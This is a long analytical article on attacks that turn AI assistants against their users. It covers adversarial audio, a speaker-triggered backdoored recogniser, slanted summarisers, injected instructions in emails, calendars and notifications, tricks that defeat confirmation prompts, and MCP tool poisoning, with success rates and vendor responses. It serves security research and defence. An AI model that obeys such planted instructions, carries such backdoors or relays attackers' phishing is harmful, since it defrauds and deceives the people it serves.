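Their method, AudioHijack, solves three problems. Some models round sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list of sound tokens, which prevents an attacker from calculating useful changes to the audio, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of the rounding. To handle requests they couldn't know in advance, they trained each clip against many sample requests and rewarded changes that drew the model's attention to the recording. They hid the changes by making them resemble the natural echo of a room.

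The researchers tested 13 open models. For each target output, they used 100 sample requests to alter one 15-second clip, then tested it on 100 new ones. Average success ranged from 84 to 94 percent for the five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools. They tested tool misuse only on the three models that support tools, and average success there ranged from 79 to 96 percent, which is the paper's headline range.

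The 79 percent is for a two-step task: listing the user's calendar events and emailing them to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed it only 59 percent of the time because it often asked the user to confirm before sending. On the other tasks, SpeechGPT was the exception, as attacks on it succeeded only 15 to 42 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 sound tokens, which gives an attacker fewer options.

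They call the changes imperceptible, but they base this on acoustic measurements and did not test human listeners. They compared each altered clip with an original to which they had already added echo, so the measurements don't count the echo as a change.

The researchers tested three hosted commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, they sent 50 clips that had already worked on their own copies of the models.

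| Misbehaviour | What the attacker wants | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | The model claims it can't hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Prompt refusal | It declines a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Disinformation | It states a falsehood as fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing delivery | It gives the user a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
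| Persona control | It takes on a different character | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | It makes a tool call the user didn't ask for | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Phishing and disinformation are relay attacks on a person, who receives the attacker's claim in the assistant's voice. These rates probably overstate how often a new clip would succeed, because the researchers sent only clips that had already succeeded. The first two agents are also hosted versions of models whose weights are public. Voxtral Small shares its sound encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a larger language model, and the success rate fell in every row. The study didn't test a service whose maker publishes no related model.

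Asking Voxtral-Mini to compare its reply with the user's request caught only 28 percent of the attacks. A detector that measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the request caught 93 percent. Its detection rate fell to 69 percent when the researchers made clips that drew less of the model's attention, a change that lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft acknowledged the findings and pointed to safeguards that developers can add to their applications, while Mistral did not respond.

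### Sound in the room

A loudspeaker, the air and a microphone all distort a sound played in a café before it reaches the model, while an audio file arrives intact. Sadasivan and colleagues made noises of two to four seconds that caused Qwen2-Audio, an open model, to output a wake phrase, either alone or followed by a command to delete calendar events or send money. Every noise worked in all ten runs when they fed it in as a file. When they played a noise through a laptop's speaker and recorded it with a phone, it never worked.

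They then applied random distortions during the search to find noises that still worked when distorted. Shifting the noise in time made no difference on its own. Also blanking out random frequency bands raised the success rate over the air to 70 percent, and adding static as well raised it to 100 percent.

An attack succeeded if the model wrote the target words. The model was not connected to a calendar or bank account, and the paper acknowledges that a product might have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password before a payment. Changing the recorded noise's sample rate by a fifth in either direction stopped the attack, as did full-strength noise reduction or compression with a neural audio codec. An attacker who expected such processing could include it in the search for the noise, as the researchers did with time shifts.

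An earlier attack called NUIT hid ordinary commands instead. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, a smart TV or a participant in a video call plays commands at frequencies people can't hear, and a phone's voice assistant picks them up. The attacker can turn down the phone's volume first so nobody hears the assistant respond.

### A recogniser that adds words for one speaker

In many voice agents, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, and a separate language model reads the transcript as the user's message. Anyone who controls the recogniser can therefore forge that message. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built a recogniser that does this when one chosen person speaks and transcribes everyone else more or less normally. The person's ordinary voice triggers the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to be present or alter the recording.

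The tampering takes two rounds of extra training. In the first, the researchers used audiobook recordings by 251 readers and added a second task, identifying the reader, so that the model's internal state would carry more information about who was speaking. In the second, they trained it on 20 minutes of the target's voice with altered transcripts, mixed with other people's speech with normal transcripts. Only two of the 20 minutes were real recordings, and a voice-cloning program produced the rest. The tests used real recordings from other sessions.

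The main target was the actress Judi Dench. In the simplest test, the recogniser had to replace whatever she said with a fixed phrase. OpenAI's Whisper-medium did so for an average of 90.2 percent of her clips across three training runs (standard deviation 14.3 points) and for 1.7 percent of other people's clips. When four other actors were the targets, the averages ranged from 49.9 to 67.7 percent, with standard deviations between 6.6 and 25.1 points, so Dench may have been an unusually easy target.

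For the relay attack, the researchers trained the recogniser to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of the transcript. Whisper added it to 93.2 percent of Dench's clips (standard deviation 5.0), and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small model that takes sound directly, to 77.4 percent (11.0). They then gave up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run to agents with access to a simulated bank, which made the transfer at these average rates:

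| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o's 57.3 percent has a standard deviation of 40.7 points, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. The paper's abstract gives 96.9 percent for insertion and up to 87.5 percent for compliance, which don't match the averages in its results. The table also leaves out clips to which the recogniser added nothing. Multiplying the rates for the two stages with Whisper suggests that 45 to 77 percent of Dench's clips would end in a transfer, depending on the agent.

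The request arrived inside the user's message with a correct *user* label, so the agents could not have told that anything was wrong, even if they had perceived roles perfectly. It would be useful to know how often the same agents make such a transfer when a user really asks for it.

In the fixed-phrase test, the tampering raised Whisper's word error rate on one benchmark of ordinary speech from 6.7 to 13.2 percent, which a careful buyer might notice. Further training on clean speech removed almost all of the tampering's effect from Whisper, even without recordings of the target. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni, where training on one clean dataset only reduced average activation for two speakers from 46.5 to 32.5 percent.

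### Models that slant their answers

An altered model can also favour one side without inserting any fixed sentence. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained a small summariser to write more positive summaries of any article that mentioned a chosen name. The attacker doesn't have to write or alter the articles.

A new politician or product doesn't have thousands of flattering summaries to train such a model on, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov connected the summariser's output to a second model that rates text as positive or negative. During training, the summariser had to match ordinary reference summaries and, when the name appeared, get a positive rating. A further term penalised it for being positive when the name was absent.

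On BBC articles, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2 to 65.3 percent when the name was present and stayed at 40.3 percent when it wasn't. A standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries barely fell, from 41.7 to 40.2, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change. But the evaluation used the same rating model as the training, and no human readers took part. One summary was rated positive for calling an escaped lion "badass", which is unlikely to improve a reader's opinion of the name in the article.

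The slant weakened as it passed down the supply chain. When a victim trained a clean model on data that included the slanted model's summaries, 53.7 percent of the new model's summaries were positive. When the victim further trained the slanted model itself on clean data, the figure was 44.8 percent, close to the original 41.2 percent. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting a slanted model by inserting many candidate names into test articles and looking for one that changes the summaries unusually strongly. This method identified the right name from a list of 40, but it requires the defender to include that name in the list.

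### Models that lead the user to the trigger

A slanted summariser has no effect until the name comes up, but *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gets the user to supply the trigger. When the user asks for code, the model gives a sound answer and offers to improve it with a particular library. If the user accepts and names the library, the next reply contains code that deletes files. If the user complains, the model apologises and blames a hallucination.

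The paper reports an effective success rate of 73.1 percent, the product of two separately measured rates. In the first experiment, language models with assigned personalities played the users and accepted the suggestion within five turns 78.9 percent of the time. The "novices" among them always accepted. In the second, DeepSeek-V3.2 delivered the harmful code in 92.7 percent of the cases where the attack called for it. The researchers also examined 2,958 real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had made a specific suggestion, and nearly half of the users accepted. This supports the idea that people follow such offers, though the offers in these conversations were harmless.

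Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples of the behaviour into the prompt without retraining any model, so the results apply most directly to someone who controls an application's prompt. GPT-5.1 resisted the method. Qwen-3.5-Plus refused nearly half the time when the harmful code deleted files, but complied 98 percent of the time when the researchers switched to disinformation.

### What each attack requires

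| Attack | Needs model weights? | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image or recording | Yes, of the target or a close relative | A file that the user gives to the model |
| Noise in the room | Yes | A loudspeaker near the user's microphone |
| Speaker-triggered recogniser | Yes, with the ability to retrain | The copy of the model that the victim installs, and about two minutes of the target's speech |
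| Slanted summariser | Yes, unless the attacker only poisons training data | The model or the data behind it |
| Invitation trap | Not as tested | The application's prompt |

Planted text, like the calendar entries and notifications that researchers have used against Google's Gemini, needs neither weights nor special equipment, so an attacker has little reason to try anything harder where text works. Hidden audio or an altered image is more useful when a person looks over the material before the model gets it. The need for weights is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because many commercial systems are built on open models, as Futurism's *The Quiet Place* points out.

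Supply-chain attacks are harder to set up, but a single tampered model can affect everyone who installs it. They also defeat any defence that inspects only the input, because the input itself can be harmless. Dench's voice is really hers, and an article that mentions the chosen name may be honest.

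## When the listener is a person

In the summary version of the invoice example, the attacker needs only one sentence from the assistant. The bookkeeper asks for a summary of the supplier's email, the assistant reports that the new bank details passed a check, and the bookkeeper updates the account number and pays. The assistant never calls the payment tool. A log of its actions would show only that it read an email, as asked, and the bookkeeper would have authorized the payment.

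This works only if the assistant delivers the sentence and the bookkeeper believes it. In demonstrations without real victims, security researchers have made Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT deliver attackers' messages in many forms. Far fewer studies have measured how people respond to such messages.

### A false alert under a true summary

The closest real match to the invoice case is Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026. The researchers wrote emails with ordinary business content and added instructions for Microsoft Copilot at the end. A sender can style such instructions so that a person doesn't notice them, but the model still reads them in the raw message. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot sometimes wrote an accurate one and then added a security alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link for securing the account.

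The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook has a Summarize button and a Copilot chat pane, and Copilot in Teams can summarise email too. When the planted instruction was blunt and the email contained little else, Copilot detected it and refused to summarise. In longer, more natural emails, the Summarize button sometimes ignored the instruction and sometimes let fragments of it through. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though it complied in some email programs. Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary followed by the attacker's text. Permiso gives no success rates, but points out that users think of all three as the same Copilot and will tend to use whichever one gives them an answer.

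Two months later, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* applied the technique to web pages. The researchers put their text in the README, or description page, of a GitHub software project and in a web page about Kosovo that they hosted themselves. They opened each page in Firefox and used the browser's option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarised the GitHub project correctly, then announced that someone had added a new device to the user's account and offered a link. The answer did not indicate that the notice came from the page.

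In another version, the notice contained a QR code. A person who scans it moves from a computer to a phone, so the address bypasses the company's link filters and the browser's warnings. A web page also doesn't have to pass the spam filters that a phishing email does, and readers have no unexpected message to be suspicious of. But the attacker has less control over who reads the page.

Both alerts are somewhat out of place. A reader might wonder why a summary of a software project contains news about their account, and a careful reader might inspect the link. The false sentence in the invoice case would answer the bookkeeper's question and contain no link. None of these demonstrations tested such an inconspicuous message on a commercial assistant.

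### Deception that fits the request

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* comes closer, because the deception follows from what the user wants. Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, researchers at the security company, put instructions in a shared document or an email that Copilot or ChatGPT would read during a task. In their example, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied that the answer was ready and gave a link. The link downloaded a web page that the assistant had just written to look like an Amazon checkout. The page asked for an email address, a password, a delivery address and card details, and sent whatever the user entered to the researchers' server.

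The attacker had chosen the fields in advance and left the rest to the assistant. A user who asked about banking could have received a page that looked like a bank's. This makes the attack more flexible than a fixed alert, but it requires more of the victim, who has to click the link, open the downloaded file, fill in the form and submit it. A second version put data that the assistant already held into the file, so opening the file was enough to leak it.

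In Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, the attacker's text was the title of a calendar invitation.

The user's calendar may add an invitation automatically, depending on its settings and whether the user has dealt with the sender before. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar tool returned their titles, and the planted title changed what Gemini told the user.

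One calendar event title made Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. Another made Gemini recommend investing in a Kickstarter project and link to its page, but only after the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events. The delay makes the source harder to trace, because the user has little reason to connect investment advice with a calendar entry from the previous answer.

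Nassi and colleagues present 14 attack scenarios in five classes. Most use Gemini's tools to do things like open windows or stream video. Four concern what the user reads or hears: abuse, spam, phishing and disinformation. The researchers demonstrated the abuse and the spam, and argued that phishing would work the same way as the spam, with a different link. For disinformation, they cited someone else's earlier demonstration.

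They also rated the risk of each scenario by combining its likely impact with how easy it would be to carry out. The paper reports that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list puts 10 of the 14 in that range, or 71 percent. Counting video streaming twice, because the researchers demonstrated it by two routes, would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent. The ratings are expert judgements, and those for false information look too low for a case like the invoice. The paper rates disinformation as a low risk with negligible financial impact because it considers mainly the effect on the user's mood, but a false statement about a bank account could cost a firm the whole payment.

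An attacker can make such advice last longer by getting the assistant to save it. Many assistants keep notes about their users and read them in later conversations. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists demonstrations by the security company Zenity, including one in which a planted memory led ChatGPT to persuade the user to do something foolish. The Jerusalem Post reports that Zenity also got Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot to use social engineering on their own users.

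### Borrowing a colleague's name or a company's address

The apparent speaker can be someone other than the assistant. In *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), the apparent speaker is the company that runs the chatbot, and in *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (SafeBreach, 2026), it is someone the user knows.

In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the attacker sends an ordinary message by WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that produces a notification on the victim's phone. When the victim asks Gemini's voice assistant to read out new notifications, the attacker's text makes Gemini announce a message that nobody sent. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a false WhatsApp message from the victim's manager asking for research documents to be uploaded to a particular online folder. The attacker had to know the manager's name to do this. In a second demonstration, the attacker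 didn't need to know any names, because the attacker instructed Gemini to attribute the false message to the first real name it found in the notifications.

Someone who distrusts an AI's advice may still trust it to read out a text message. SafeBreach adds that people tend to have messages read aloud when they aren't holding their phones, for instance while driving, so they are unlikely to check the screen.

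Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe attacks on people who may never have used the chatbot. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented the research at the DEF CON 34 security conference. One unnamed company had a support chatbot that could email users a transcript and continue the conversation by email. The chatbot identified people by the sender's address, which anyone can forge. The attacker emailed it from the victim's forged address and asked it to write specific text. The chatbot then sent its reply, now a phishing message, to the victim from the company's real support address.

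Another attack deceived the company's customers through its own website. Many support chatbots search a copy of their company's web pages for answers, and some of these copies include comments from public forums. The researchers posted a comment mentioning a promotional code that didn't exist. Once the chatbot's software copied the site again, the chatbot would give the false code to customers who asked about discounts and cite the comment as a source. Staff who checked the citation saw what looked like an ordinary internal document.

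Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say the research earned more than $50,000 in rewards. That sum also covers attacks that broke into accounts or bypassed login codes, so it doesn't show how much companies would pay for reports of deceptive messages alone.

### When the person is supposed to be the safeguard

Many products ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, and many firms have an employee approve what an agent drafts. Franklin and colleagues describe "human-in-the-loop traps" that target these people, and SafeBreach's research includes a working example.

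After the calendar research, Google stopped Gemini from obeying planted commands triggered when the user said something like "thanks". SafeBreach's attempts to use the old method all failed. But Gemini still opened the window when it asked whether to do so and the user said yes. SafeBreach inferred that the safeguard checked whether the user's reply matched Gemini's last output. An attacker would therefore need the user to say "yes" while thinking they were answering a different question.

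The researchers found two ways to get one. In the first, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker would probably take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the English question. In the second, Gemini displayed the question about the window as the text of a link, which its voice output skipped. The user heard only an apology for an error and the question "are you there?" The same trick made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily reading of recent messages.

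In these demonstrations, the safeguard received a real answer from the user. But a confirmation step protects people only if they hear the same question that the software records.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found similar gaps in systems where support staff supervise an agent. An email can carry a formatted version and a plain-text version that don't have to match. The employee reads a harmless request to reset a password in the formatted version, while the agent reads the attacker's instructions in the plain text. The attacker's server can also send one image to the employee's mail program and a different one to the agent. In a third case, the attacker typed a fake earlier exchange into an email, and the staff console displayed part of it as an approved message from the company's support team.

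These examples show that even a careful reviewer may lack the information needed to spot an attack, but not how often reviewers miss an attack when they have the evidence.

### How vendors responded

| Attack | Reported | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar titles in Gemini (Nassi and colleagues) | 22 February 2025 | Google added several defences before the researchers published |
| Notifications in Gemini (SafeBreach) | 17 August 2025 | Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that a better classifier had mitigated the attacks |
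| Phishing pages from Copilot (Radware) | 16 January 2026 | Microsoft passed the report to its product team |
| Email summaries in Copilot (Permiso) | 23 January 2026 | Microsoft reproduced the attack within five days, finished its fix on 11 March and published it as CVE-2026-26133 |
| Phishing pages from ChatGPT (Radware) | 31 January 2026 | OpenAI's reporting programme classed it as "Not Applicable" |
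| Page summaries in ChatGPT (Permiso) | 29 April 2026 | The programme could not reproduce the first report, and classed a revised one as not applicable and then as a duplicate |

Radware later found that its attacks no longer worked on either product. Permiso mentioned no fix in its 29 May account of the ChatGPT case.

The companies disagreed over whether a deceptive message is a security flaw. Bugcrowd, which handled the reports for OpenAI, said that in OpenAI's view Radware had not shown how its attack differed from others that persuade someone to open a malicious file. Radware answered that its victim starts the conversation, is waiting for a reply, and gets the link from a system they already trust. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would likewise treat a phishing text inside a chat transcript as information rather than an urgent bug.

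OpenAI's objection has some merit, because the victim in Radware's attack has to take many steps. But Radware's reply is a claim about human behaviour that its researchers didn't test on anyone. How much these attacks add to ordinary phishing depends on how much more people trust a link from an assistant than one from a stranger.

### Why people might trust the message

Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw, thinks the difference is large. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes him as most struck by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. He argues that people have spent years learning to distrust email, but not summary panels. But this is an expert's impression of his own demonstration, and he knew the alert was fake.

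Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, offer a more detailed explanation. In their account, someone who gets an unexpected email asks whether it is safe, while someone who has given an assistant a job asks whether the job is done. They connect this with older findings on automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little. They add that fluent, confident writing makes a source seem credible, and that a conversational style leads people to apply the social rules they use with one another.

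All of this is plausible. But to show that the assistant's voice makes a false message more persuasive, researchers would have to give the message to some people in an email and to others in an assistant's summary, then compare how many acted on it. Neither of the two large user studies, by Li and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, makes that comparison. They test only whether people notice a compromised assistant and whether a manipulated answer changes their choices.

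### Do people notice?

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online and asked each to complete three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing the best job applicant or planning a trip. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of applicants. In the travel task, a tampered tool description made the agent inflate a competitor's price to favour one vendor. With GPT-4o, the attacks worked on the agent 98.9 percent of the time, so nearly all participants faced the intended deception.

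The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Afterwards, they asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The share who noticed was 8.6 percent with only a static notice at the start, 20.0 percent with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0 percent with a pop-up that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7 percent with the notice and 17.2 percent with the pop-up could explain what had happened.

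Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, as having perceived an attack. The paper also gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The reported percentages fit a pop-up group of 60, which would mean about 20 people per task.

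With so few people, the results for single tasks are rough, but they follow a pattern that makes sense:

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Noticed with the notice | Noticed with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Wrote a poor letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Stopped using its search tool | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel | Inflated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Leaked private information and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

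The pop-up helped much more when the damage was visible in the answer. The user could catch a false price only by looking it up elsewhere. The bookkeeper is in the same position, because a false statement that the bank details passed a check looks just like a true one. The pop-up also works only if other software has already recognised the output as suspicious.

Three quarters of the participants had said they felt able to spot problems with AI, but the more and less confident groups noticed at almost the same rate, between 8 and 9 percent. The paper also reports an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals did worse than other users, but the gap with the static notice (6.8 versus 9.6 percent) could easily be chance. A firmer finding is that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for those with less education.

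Warnings sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. Participants who saw reminders or pop-ups but missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One IT professional said that the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety". They had taken the warnings as a sign that the system was well made.

The study has no group that worked with an honest agent, so it can't show how many people would have reported something odd anyway. Some of its attacks leaked data or disabled a tool, and are not relay attacks. Most importantly, the study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have acted on the agent's answer, and someone who misses an attack can still ignore the advice.

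In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people thought they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. It gave good advice on the first three tasks, then switched without notice to a model trained to give bad advice on the last two. The sample is too small for reliable rates, but the design copies a realistic sequence in which people come to trust an assistant before someone compromises it. The title, which appears to be a participant's remark, suggests that spotting bad advice doesn't always stop a person from following it.

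### Do people choose what the assistant recommends?

The best evidence on people's choices comes from *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025). Many chatbots and websites suggest ready-made prompts. The attacker in this paper is a provider who rewords these prompts so that the model mentions a particular brand more often, rather than planting text in a document. The user sends the prompt willingly and can read all of it.

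The method replaces a few words with synonyms. A single prompt can have thousands of possible versions, so the researchers rank them without generating full answers. For a prompt x and a set T of words that suggest the brand (such as "Apple" and "MacBook"), they calculate

ℓ(x) = −log p(the answer begins with a word or phrase from T | x)

and choose the version with the lowest ℓ, which is the one most likely to make the model start with the brand. This requires the model's token probabilities, which open models provide. An attacker without them could try many paraphrases and count how often each one produced the brand.

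The researchers tested six small open models and collected 1,000 answers to each prompt. In the most extreme case, the rewording made the model 78.3 percentage points more likely to mention the target. That figure describes the model's output and is far from typical. For brands that the model already mentioned in some of its answers, but no more than half, the average increase was between 0.43 and 2.05 points, depending on the model. But an attacker can test many prompts in advance and publish only the most effective ones.

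For the user study, Lin and colleagues chose the prompts with the largest increases among products that people might plausibly ask a chatbot about. They asked 845 people to imagine shopping for one of six products. Each person saw either the original or the reworded prompt and one of the model's answers to it, then said which brand they would pick.

| Product | Picked the target brand, original prompt | Picked it, reworded prompt | Noticed it as a recommendation, original | Noticed it, reworded |
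|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% | 57.1% | 33.8% | 80.0% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 78.2% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% | 22.7% | 58.6% |
| Games console | 0.0% | 11.2% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% | 38.0% | 58.4% |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

The change in people's choices was statistically significant for four of the six products, all but internet providers and laptops. The largest change was 32 points, for televisions. People were more likely to notice a brand when the answer mentioned it early, which supports the decision to aim for the first words.

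Participants saw almost nothing wrong with the reworded prompts or their answers. The researchers compared the original and reworded versions on eight measures for each product, including clarity, satisfaction and whether anything stood out. The two versions were statistically equivalent in 42 of the 48 comparisons. The reworded prompt about games consoles seemed less clear than the original, but participants preferred the answers to the reworded prompt about parcel delivery.

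This is a measured effect on people, with a proper comparison group, which the product demonstrations lack. But the deception was mild, since the brands were real, the recommendations weren't necessarily false, and nobody spent any money. The researchers asked participants to choose based on the answer in front of them, so a brand that appeared more often was bound to have a better chance. A shopper who already had a favourite or read reviews elsewhere might be harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues also left political topics out of the user study to avoid upsetting participants.

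## When the listener is a tool

An attacker trying to reach a tool has to get past the model and the software around it, but then has nobody to persuade. A bookkeeper who reads a false summary may doubt it and phone the supplier, but a payment service checks only the login and format of a request and runs it if it passes.

### How text becomes an action

A tool call starts as text that the model writes, based on a list of tools from the developer. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool takes and the type of each one. In the invoice example, the model might write

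`pay(account: "4471-0926", amount: 4800, invoice: "2041")`

The software around the model recognises this passage, checks it against the schema, and sends it to the payment service with a credential, such as an access token that the firm issued when it set up the assistant. The service checks that the credential is valid and allows payments, and that the account number is well formed, then makes the payment.

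The request is the same whether the model copied the account number from the firm's supplier records, the bookkeeper's message or a stranger's email, so nothing in it shows who chose the number. In Hardy's story of the confused deputy, the user gave the billing file's name directly to the compiler, whereas here the outsider never contacts the payment service.

An outsider can use this arrangement in three ways:

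| Relay | What the outsider determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen call | The action itself | The assistant makes a payment that nobody requested |
| Chosen argument | A value inside an action the user wanted | The assistant pays the right invoice into the wrong account |
| Interpreted output | Text that another program treats as a command | The assistant's answer contains an image address, and the browser contacts it |

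Suppose the bookkeeper asks only for a summary of the supplier's email, and the email contains a hidden command to pay a $4,800 deposit. If the assistant obeys, the outsider has chosen which tool it calls. The control flow is wrong, because a summary requires no payment. Anyone who compares the bookkeeper's request with the log can spot the problem, and a developer can prevent it by not giving the assistant the payment tool for tasks that only involve reading.

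Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The assistant calls the right tool but takes the account number from the outsider's email, and the log shows that it did its job. The email only has to announce new bank details, so even a model that never follows instructions in emails could make this payment.

A human clerk can fall for the same letter, and invoice fraud is much older than language models. But the clerk has to look at the number to type it, and may remember the old one. When an assistant fills in the form, a person might never see the number.

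### Instructions inside a tool's description

The attacker's text can also come from a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the common standard for connecting models to tools. Anyone can publish an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The user's application connects to several servers, gets each server's list of tools, and puts the tools' names and descriptions into the context window. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) explains that a description is free text with no length limit. The notes on each argument and the results that a tool returns also reach the model unchecked.

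Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit tool descriptions and named the technique tool poisoning. The researchers wrote a tool whose code only added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular AI programming application. But the tool's description told the model to read a file of login details for other services and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It also told the model to pass both to the tool as a "sidenote" and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When the user asked for a sum, the agent did all of this. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

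Their other experiment closely matches the chosen argument in the payment branch. They connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered the addition tool. The addition tool's description falsely stated that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email someone, it called the trusted tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The agent still sent an email, as the user had asked, so the only sign of the change was in the call's arguments.

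Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, explains on his website that the attack works because most applications join all the tool descriptions into one prompt. The model treats that prompt as part of its standing instructions, so a sentence about one tool can change how the model uses another. His account and the Invariant Labs disclosure give no success rates, and they count as one demonstration because they cover the same experiments.

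MCP is supposed to stop a malicious server from reaching the others. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* found that a server can get around this by instructing the model to act as a "message relay and execution proxy". The security company's test description claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system in which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tested added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

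The tool's description enters the context window as soon as the application connects, before the model calls any tool, so asking the user to approve each call doesn't keep it out. The user may still see the altered command, but people often ask an assistant for help with commands they don't understand, so they are unlikely to recognise a harmful addition.

Reading the descriptions before installing a server doesn't protect against a "rug pull", which Invariant Labs describes as a server changing a description after the user has approved it. Many applications fetch descriptions again without displaying them, so the user would have no reason to recheck them.

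### Malicious servers in use

Attackers have since tried this outside the laboratory. SC Media reports that SANDWORM_MODE, a self-spreading program in packages for JavaScript developers, wrote a malicious MCP server into a hidden folder on its victims' computers. The server offered three tools with plausible names for programming work, and their descriptions contained instructions for AI coding assistants to steal credentials silently. According to Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a later campaign called Deadbugz put a malicious server into several software projects. The server offered two harmless tools at first, but after three tool calls it supplied descriptions with instructions to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials. These reports show that attackers planted the descriptions, but not how many assistants obeyed them.

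Such servers seem to be rare in the official MCP registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026 and searched the source code of 14,353 for known weaknesses. The scan found no tool poisoning, which puts the statistical upper limit at about 0.03 percent of the scanned servers. But it looked for typical wording, so it would miss disguised instructions, as well as servers like SANDWORM_MODE's that reach the victim's disk without the registry.

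The census does show how easily a rug pull could go unnoticed. The registry keeps no history of tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether one has changed. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

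A malicious server doesn't always need to deceive the model. In September 2025 Koi Security found one in *postmark-mcp*, an unofficial copy of a tool for sending email. Fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every message. The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total, according to The Hacker News (2025). The model made the call its user wanted and the server added the extra recipient afterwards, so this was an ordinary malicious program rather than a ventriloquist-style attack.

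Software makers use a similar point to argue that tool poisoning is not their problem. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. LangChain, whose library many developers use to build agents, said its job was to pass on the server's information exactly.

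Microsoft's reply is somewhat persuasive in a case like *postmark-mcp*, where the user had already trusted the server with their email. It is less persuasive for the addition tool, because the user had trusted that server with only two numbers, and the tool's description gave the server control over email that another server handled.

### How often models comply

Shaikh and Montaruli also measured how often poisoned tools work. In each trial they gave an agent a harmless task, a trustworthy server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Their own web server recorded anything the agent sent it. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026, through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and one direct connection to the models.

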